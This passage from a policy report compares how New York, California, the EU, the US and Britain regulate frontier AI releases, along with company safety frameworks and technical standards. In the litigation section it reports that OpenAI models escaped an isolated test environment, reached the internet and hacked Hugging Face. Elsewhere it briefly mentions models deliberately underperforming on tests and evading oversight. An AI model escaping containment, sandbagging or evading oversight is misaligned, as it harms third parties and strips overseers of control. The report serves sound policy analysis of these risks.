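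New York's original RAISE Act went further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists the act, including the ban, as law from 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" when she signed it. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the whole article, and the ban never took effect.

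"Unreasonable risk" was a vague acceptance criterion, but the state set it. For Model X, the Attorney General could have asked a court whether three successful attacks in 500 hours made the risk of release unreasonable. Under the amended act, the question is whether the company did what its own framework promised.

### One document for the law and another for ambition

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework to comply with the law and kept an older safety policy, so a promise's legal force depends on which document it appears in.

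Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves as its framework under that law and other regulation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, for which the current voluntary policy has no capability threshold.

In May 2026 OpenAI made a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework still defines OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. The two documents differ on three points that affect what the state can enforce.

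**What counts as a catastrophe.** OpenAI's Governance Framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would meet the law's test but fall short of the death toll OpenAI mentions. The difference may not matter in court, because OpenAI elsewhere ties the document to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI reserves the right to use a different definition for its Preparedness Framework.

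The Governance Framework also covers more kinds of risk than the Preparedness Framework's three. It adds nuclear and radiological weapons and harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and treats self-improvement as part of a wider category, loss of control. OpenAI has not set risk tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, which are based largely on the amount of computing used in training. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those computing thresholds, so it can cover a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

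The Governance Framework's risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. If a model did damage in testing, OpenAI might therefore have breached the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, without clearly breaching the Governance Framework, which is binding.

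Under both the Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI itself decides whether to release a model. Under the Governance Framework, it "may solicit and obtain" input from external experts, including independent evaluators and specialists who test its safeguards, but it does not promise to do so for any particular release. When outside experts do comment on a proposed release, their opinions assist the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also reviews safeguards under the Preparedness Framework.

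For biological weapons, the second of the Governance Framework's three tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, so the trial of Model X would count against the model under either document.

OpenAI promises in the Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. The state can enforce that promise, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. To win a case, the Attorney General would probably need an internal record showing that OpenAI judged the risk too high, or evidence that nobody had made the judgment.

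Procedural promises are easier to enforce because an investigator can check them against documents and their dates. OpenAI, for example, has committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, reviewing its framework at least once a year, and publishing material changes within 30 days.

The Attorney General could try to enforce the promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework in two ways. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI claimed to apply a safeguard from its voluntary policy and did not, the claim could violate SB 53 even though failing to apply the safeguard would not. The Attorney General could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is itself a "frontier AI framework", since SB 53 defines the term as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.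 OpenAI would presumably reply that it has already named a different document as its framework, and a court would have to decide.

### Whether the split protects good promises

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate so that it can describe what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements. OpenAI likewise wants its Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks.

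A good reason to keep experimental promises out of the binding document is that a company facing a possible penalty for every missed target would have an incentive to publish only what it was sure to do. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late and thought the extra time improved the results. If the deadline had been in a binding framework, the delay would have been a violation, and a cautious lawyer might have advised the company not to promise a date.

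Anthropic's own case for SB 53 offers an argument against the split. The company welcomed the law because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. With two documents, the law does this only for the commitments the company chooses to put in the binding one.

The split is hardest to defend for promises that already govern releases, such as a safeguard that must be in place before launch, because a company has tested these in practice and should know whether it can keep them. Developers could put these conditions in the compliance framework and leave forecasts and research goals in the voluntary policy, though SB 53 does not require them to.

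### Complaints and lawsuits so far

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on a single sentence in a framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

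OpenAI denied the charge. It called the wording ambiguous and pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this autonomy, but concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

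The Midas Project's complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. The Governance Framework, which OpenAI published three months later, promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels, but it does not tie specific safeguards against misbehaviour to any of its cyber tiers. Anyone making the same complaint under the new document would have far fewer specific commitments to cite. The timing alone does not show why OpenAI wrote it.

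California is investigating OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states joined in demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. At the end of September California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which his office described as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened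 safeguards across its research systems.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

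Those general grounds do not depend on what a developer has written in a framework, so the state can argue in its nuisance claim that the testing was dangerous even if OpenAI's documents allowed it. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. Under its definitions, the attack would be a reportable incident only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI had broken its framework would depend on what the company had promised.

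## Requirements set and checked by public authorities

California and New York hold a developer to its own framework, however lenient it is. People who want public authorities to go further point to who bears the risk. If Model X helped somebody release a pathogen, most of the victims would never have bought access to it and would have had no say in whether the company set a sensible limit on successful attacks. The developer earns the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of the harm.

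Competition strengthens the argument for public requirements, because a rule that binds every developer would weaken Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. Unlike outside evaluators who work at the company's invitation, a public authority can also have legal power to demand test data and take a model off the market.

The European Union has given most of these powers to its executive, the European Commission. The EU's rules set out in some detail how a developer must decide whether to release a model, but they let the developer decide how much risk is tolerable.

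### Four duties and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

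Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of this settles whether the company may release Model X after three successful attacks in 500 hours. Much of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers a small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission.

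The experts who chaired the drafting had 5 to 15 providers in mind. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add criteria based on what models can do.

### Model X under the Code

A company that signs the safety chapter must approve a framework internally at least two weeks before Model X goes on the market, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as after a given amount of computing. It must complete a full assessment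 before release.

The company begins the assessment by listing risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It would have to consider whether Model X could help with unlawful surveillance, for example, though the company itself decides whether that risk is systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

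The company then analyses the risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The trial with eighty novices would not meet that condition if the scenario involves a skilled attacker. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, the final estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

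The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that emerge later, tests that missed something, and safeguards that attackers may get around.

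A margin could change the decision on Model X. Suppose the company can tolerate an average of fewer than five successful attacks per 500 hours. Three successes in one test don't establish that the average is below five. If the average were exactly five, and successes came independently at a steady rate, a 500-hour test would produce three or fewer about 27 percent of the time and one or none only 4 percent of the time. A company that wanted 95 percent confidence could therefore release Model X only if the testers succeeded at most once. The Code requires a margin appropriate to the risk but doesn't prescribe how to calculate it, so a company could defend a smaller margin.

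Under the Code, a company may release a model if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to further development and use, so a finding of unacceptable risk can stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Who is responsible, and what the AI Office receives

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describes an arrangement that normally satisfies the requirement:

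- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the process.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and must not also run research or products.
- An internal audit head or similar person reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

These roles could require some companies to reorganise. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cautions that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. The company must describe how it reached its final decision on Model X, but the Code does not specify which of these people makes that decision.

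The company puts that description in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only the transcripts in which Model X refused.

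The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Officials may therefore not see the complete evidence until three weeks after customers start using the model. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

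The deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. A company must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. The July attack on Hugging Face would seem to fall under the five-day rule, but it might not have required a report under California's narrower definition.

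### When a company needs outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. "Independent" excludes anyone who depends on the company financially or operationally. The company must give evaluators adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

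A company may go without outside evaluators if it searched for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the company uses a safety margin, this added uncertainty should lead it to set a stricter limit.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands. The company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

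1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to each risk separately. If Model X were a cheaper version of an older model, equally poor at biology but better at hacking, it could skip the outside biology tests but would still need the cyber tests. A new flagship that beats its predecessors on the relevant benchmarks should not qualify for the exception. The exception saves repeated work on weaker models, but it depends on benchmarks the company runs itself. Small gains could also add up if each model became the reference for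 the next.

Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. If they advised against releasing Model X, the company could still release it after explaining in its Model Report whether and how their findings had influenced the decision. The AI Office would learn of the disagreement because the Model Report includes any available evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality agreements.

### What the company still decides

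| Question | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Which of the others are systemic |
| What triggers action? | Measurable tiers of capability | Where each tier begins |
| What evidence is needed? | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators | The particular tests and the way of estimating risk |
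| How much risk is tolerable? | A written justification and a safety margin | The level of risk and the size of the margin |
| Who decides? | Separate roles for managing and monitoring risk | Who makes the final decision |

In the Code's final text, the tiers must be measurable, but a company can define them by capability alone and argue in words that the remaining risk is acceptable. Summaries can make the Code sound stricter than it is. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes it as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk.

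CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own risk tolerance but sees value in making them choose it beforehand. A company that has written down a limit cannot quietly raise it on release day. It can still raise the limit by updating its framework, as companies can in California, but it must show the new version and its reasons to the AI Office, which could question whether the framework was still state of the art.

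That standard partly depends on the industry. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as work at the forefront that goes beyond best practice. This definition should push each company to improve on its competitors' methods. It is less useful to officials deciding what risk is tolerable, because there may be no leading method to copy.

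The guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that the Code would make companies' practices safer by turning the Act's broad duties into concrete standards. The prediction is plausible for testing and documentation, where the Code is specific. But a company can meet the Code's formal requirements for acceptance criteria and still choose a limit that many people would find too high.

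### What signing the Code proves

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers that comply with a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Until one exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Summaries of the Act often credit signatories of the Code with the same presumption, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

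The confusion may come partly from the Code's wording. Under the Code, a company that adopts the four-part arrangement described above is presumed to have met the measure on responsibilities. This presumption applies only to that measure and does not show that the company has met its duties under the Act.

The European Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Act's *Recital 117*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to go further and approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply the law), giving it general validity across the EU. General validity is still different from the presumption that Article 55 attaches to harmonised standards.

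With a presumption of conformity, officials investigating Model X would start by assuming that the company had met the duties covered by the standard. A signatory of the Code can instead present its framework, tests and Model Report as evidence, but officials can still find that it has breached Article 55.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same four duties. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

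Meta could submit its own framework, test results and security measures, and argue that together they meet each duty. It would have more freedom over the method but less certainty about what officials would accept. Its 2025 rule on models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe might be disputed, because Article 55 contains no general exemption for dangers that rival models also pose. The Code's only exemption of that kind lets a signatory omit the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

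### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the law firm Steptoe, did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission now has three main powers under the EU AI Act. *Article 91* lets it request documents and information if it states the purpose and a deadline. *Article 92* lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* lets it ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated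 concern".

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can require these measures, the most extreme being withdrawal and recall, even though Article 93 uses the word "request". The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. Fines on model providers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for the Act's transparency rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, far above California's maximum.

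These powers let the Commission stop a company from offering a model, although usually after the company has released it. The company doesn't need permission to release Model X. If officials found the Model Report unconvincing, they could ask questions, test the model and eventually have it withdrawn, but customers could use it in the meantime, and a recall would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

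The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within about a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

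Requests for information are the mildest of the three powers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation. Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

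US pressure and staffing could hold the Commission back. President Trump has attacked EU fines on American technology companies and threatened the bloc with retaliation. The AI Office also needs people who can judge a frontier developer's evidence. In July 2025 the Code's chairs called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

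### Government testers in the United States and Britain

American and British officials can test models before release but depend on the companies' cooperation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI's evaluations focus on national security risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

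On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that expands this cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that companies may give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. The order gave several agencies 60 days to carry out its instructions. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), it also provides for classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency.

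Classified tests could cover methods of attack that the government would never publish, and a developer could not easily train a model to pass them. But outsiders could not check whether the tests were good. Thirty calendar days is also a short time for testing, because it contains about 21 working days, roughly the period that the EU's Code describes as suitable for one evaluation. If testers found a serious weakness in Model X, the company would have little time to fix it and have the model retested before the planned launch.

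The order does not make government approval a condition of release. A company can decline to take part, and the 30-day window gives officials no veto over one that does. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House denied it was conducting oversight of AI models. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

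According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Civil penalties under the bill could reach $250,000 per violation per day.

The UK AI Security Institute can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot use a frontier AI law to stop the release. The Code's chairs pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's edition that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the British and European institutes as having established direct oversight of frontier models is therefore too strong for Britain. The chairs still admired the British institute's staff. It had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above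 normal government salaries and hiring quickly. The chairs feared that many of the people the AI Office needed would go to Britain instead.

### Approval before release

A manufacturer normally cannot sell a drug until it has run trials, submitted the results and received the regulator's approval. None of these arrangements for AI gives officials that power. In May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that AI undergo a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

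For Model X, the company would submit the results of the biology trial and the 500 hours of attacks, and officials would decide whether three successes were too many. The company could not sell the model until they approved it. A weak or late report would delay the company's launch, whereas under the EU's rules officials have to act to remove a model from the market.

The main objection to requiring official approval before release is that it would delay useful products without making the decision much better. Drug trials can measure what happens to patients, but no comparable trial can measure how often an AI model would lead to a real attack. Officials would therefore be judging the same indirect evidence as the company, with less knowledge of the model. They would also have reason to be slow, since the public is more likely to blame them for approving a dangerous model than for delaying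 a useful one. Developers in other countries could release their models in the meantime.

Supporters can reply that the review need not cover many models. It could apply only to the 5 to 15 developers the Code's chairs had in mind, exempt models no more dangerous than ones already approved, and set officials a deadline. The testing it would require also has some expert support. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 98 percent of respondents considered independent audits before deployment technically feasible, and between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that the audits would effectively reduce that risk. But these answers concerned independent assessment, and someone who supports that may still oppose a government veto.

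A deadline would limit the delay, but officials would still not know how many successful attacks are too many. Companies face the same uncertainty today and release models anyway, with revenue at stake. The stronger argument for prior approval is therefore about who should make an uncertain decision, rather than about better measurements. Approval before sale would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To prevent that kind of harm, officials would also need a say in training and internal testing.

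## Technical standards and what certification shows

Regulators in other industries often judge companies or products against technical standards, which are specifications that experts agree on and a recognised standards body approves. A standard for AI releases could give officials, companies and auditors a common basis for judging Model X. Most of the standards that AI companies cite today cover how an organisation manages risk rather than how much risk its product may pose.

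*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as an example of a limit on the product. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A design that fails more often is unacceptable, however well the manufacturer runs its safety department.

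A management standard requires an organisation to have policies, responsible people, a procedure for assessing risk and regular checks on its own work. A company can meet such a standard and still release a dangerous product if it follows its procedure carefully but tolerates a lot of risk.

Standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An attack using Model X would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. Their deaths count directly under the medical definition, but they count under the general one only if the company includes public safety among its objectives.

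### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A certified company must:

- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, with top management accountable;
- set its own criteria for acceptable risk and assess its risks against them;
- assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society;
- choose controls, and justify leaving out any on the standard's reference list;
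- keep records, audit itself, review the results and correct failures.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. Companies hire private certification bodies, and national accreditation bodies check that those certifiers are competent. The certifier's auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate covers only the activities named in its scope. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

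Suppose the developer of Model X holds a certificate covering all its model development. The certificate is relevant to all six questions about a release, but the company still supplies the decisive part of nearly every answer.

| Question | What the certificate shows | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | It has a procedure for finding risks | How seriously to treat biological weapons |
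| What triggers action? | It has written risk criteria | Whether twelve successes against four is too many |
| What evidence is needed? | It documents its assessments | Whether paper plans and 500 hours of attacks are enough |
| Who decides? | It has assigned responsibilities | Who can block the release |
| Who checks? | Internal auditors and a certifier examine the management system | Whether outsiders test the model |
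| What follows a breach? | It must correct the failure, and can lose the certificate | Whether to delay or withdraw the model |

An auditor who sampled the record for Model X should report a failure if the company had skipped its own risk assessment. But if the company had done the assessment properly and set the limit at fifty successful attacks, the auditor would have little ground to object. The yearly audit might also come months after the launch. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide one.

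The certificate still has some value because it requires a company to keep records and assign responsibilities, so the company will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about the biology result. An auditor or a court could also use those records.

### Frameworks without a certificate

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary guidance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists its four functions as governance, map, measure and manage. An organisation using the framework assigns responsibilities, works out where and how a system could do harm, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about them. NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk or issue certificates, and a company may adopt only the parts it finds useful.

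OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because it would still be true if OpenAI departed from any particular provision of either document. A claim of certification is easier to check because it names a standard, and a certifier can confirm the certificate's scope and dates.

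### Security certificates and RAND's levels

OpenAI makes firmer claims about information security. It lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the ways it validates its security controls. ISO 27001 works much like ISO/IEC 42001, in that a company identifies threats to its information, chooses controls and shows a certifier that it runs them systematically.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and issues a report rather than a certificate. For a Type I report, the firm gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The Type II report is therefore better evidence that, for example, two people approved each access to a model's weights.

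Readers need to know which systems an audit covered, because a report on the service that handles customers' data may not help them judge the research computers that store an unreleased model's weights. OpenAI says its security programme protects model weights, training data and customer data, but its framework does not state the scope of the certificate or the SOC 2 audits.

Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies a type of attacker that every company must be able to stop. RAND's five security levels do, which makes them closer to a performance requirement. A company at level 1 can withstand amateurs, and one at level 2 can withstand professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 adds ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and level 5 adds their top-priority operations. A company at level 2 and a company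 at level 4 could both hold an ISO 27001 certificate.

The scale is useful for release conditions because a company can require stronger security as its models become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind cites RAND levels 2, 3 or 4 in its framework. Anthropic's industry recommendation on new biological weapons refers to level 4.

RAND did not attach a certification scheme to its levels, so a company that claims level 3 is giving its own assessment unless it brings in an outside tester. The levels also cover only theft of the weights. The attackers who beat Model X's safeguards three times were acting as users, so even level 5 security would not have stopped them.

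### The European standards cover other products

The first European standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for the standard, describes its requirements for quality management systems at organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission published its decision in the EU's Official Journal.

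According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publication in the journal gives a standard the presumption of conformity. The new standard, EN 18286, supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. High-risk systems include software for uses such as hiring or access to education. A company that sells hiring software can now use EN 18286 to meet that duty. The developer of Model X gets no such presumption for its systemic-risk duties under Article 55.

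The other planned standards also focus on high-risk systems. The European Commission requested the standards to support the Act's requirements for these systems, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a guide for organisations that provide them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the key standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Even with those drafts finished, developers of general-purpose models would still have the Code of Practice as their main tool for showing compliance.

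An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, even for a high-risk system. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act's final text. It is therefore not part of the European set of standards.

### What company frameworks lack

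Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that company safety frameworks "do not fully align with international risk management standards". They drew on work by Ziosi and colleagues, who compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI companion ISO/IEC 23894, and several safety standards.

The largest gap between the standards and company frameworks is that the standards call for an estimate of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, while companies mostly describe what a model can do and tie safeguards to those capabilities. The biology trial might put Model X above a threshold, but companies seldom explain how likely an attack then becomes. It is also unclear whether a company's "high" level for cyberattacks represents the same risk as its "high" level for biology. Companies that combine several tests rarely explain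 how much weight each one gets.

Companies also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas risk management standards require a procedure for finding dangers, including unlisted ones, and an account of what the organisation doesn't know. Company frameworks often don't explain why a threshold was chosen or commit staff and money to managing risk. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could cause harm. Several AI companies compare new models with old ones, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether they examine the differences in this way.

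*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on finding unknown risks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

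The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall without new science. The potential gain was largest in governance, where they could copy arrangements that other industries have used for years.

These scores measure only written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices could score badly. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote this study. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company's commitments differ from one group's idea of good risk management.

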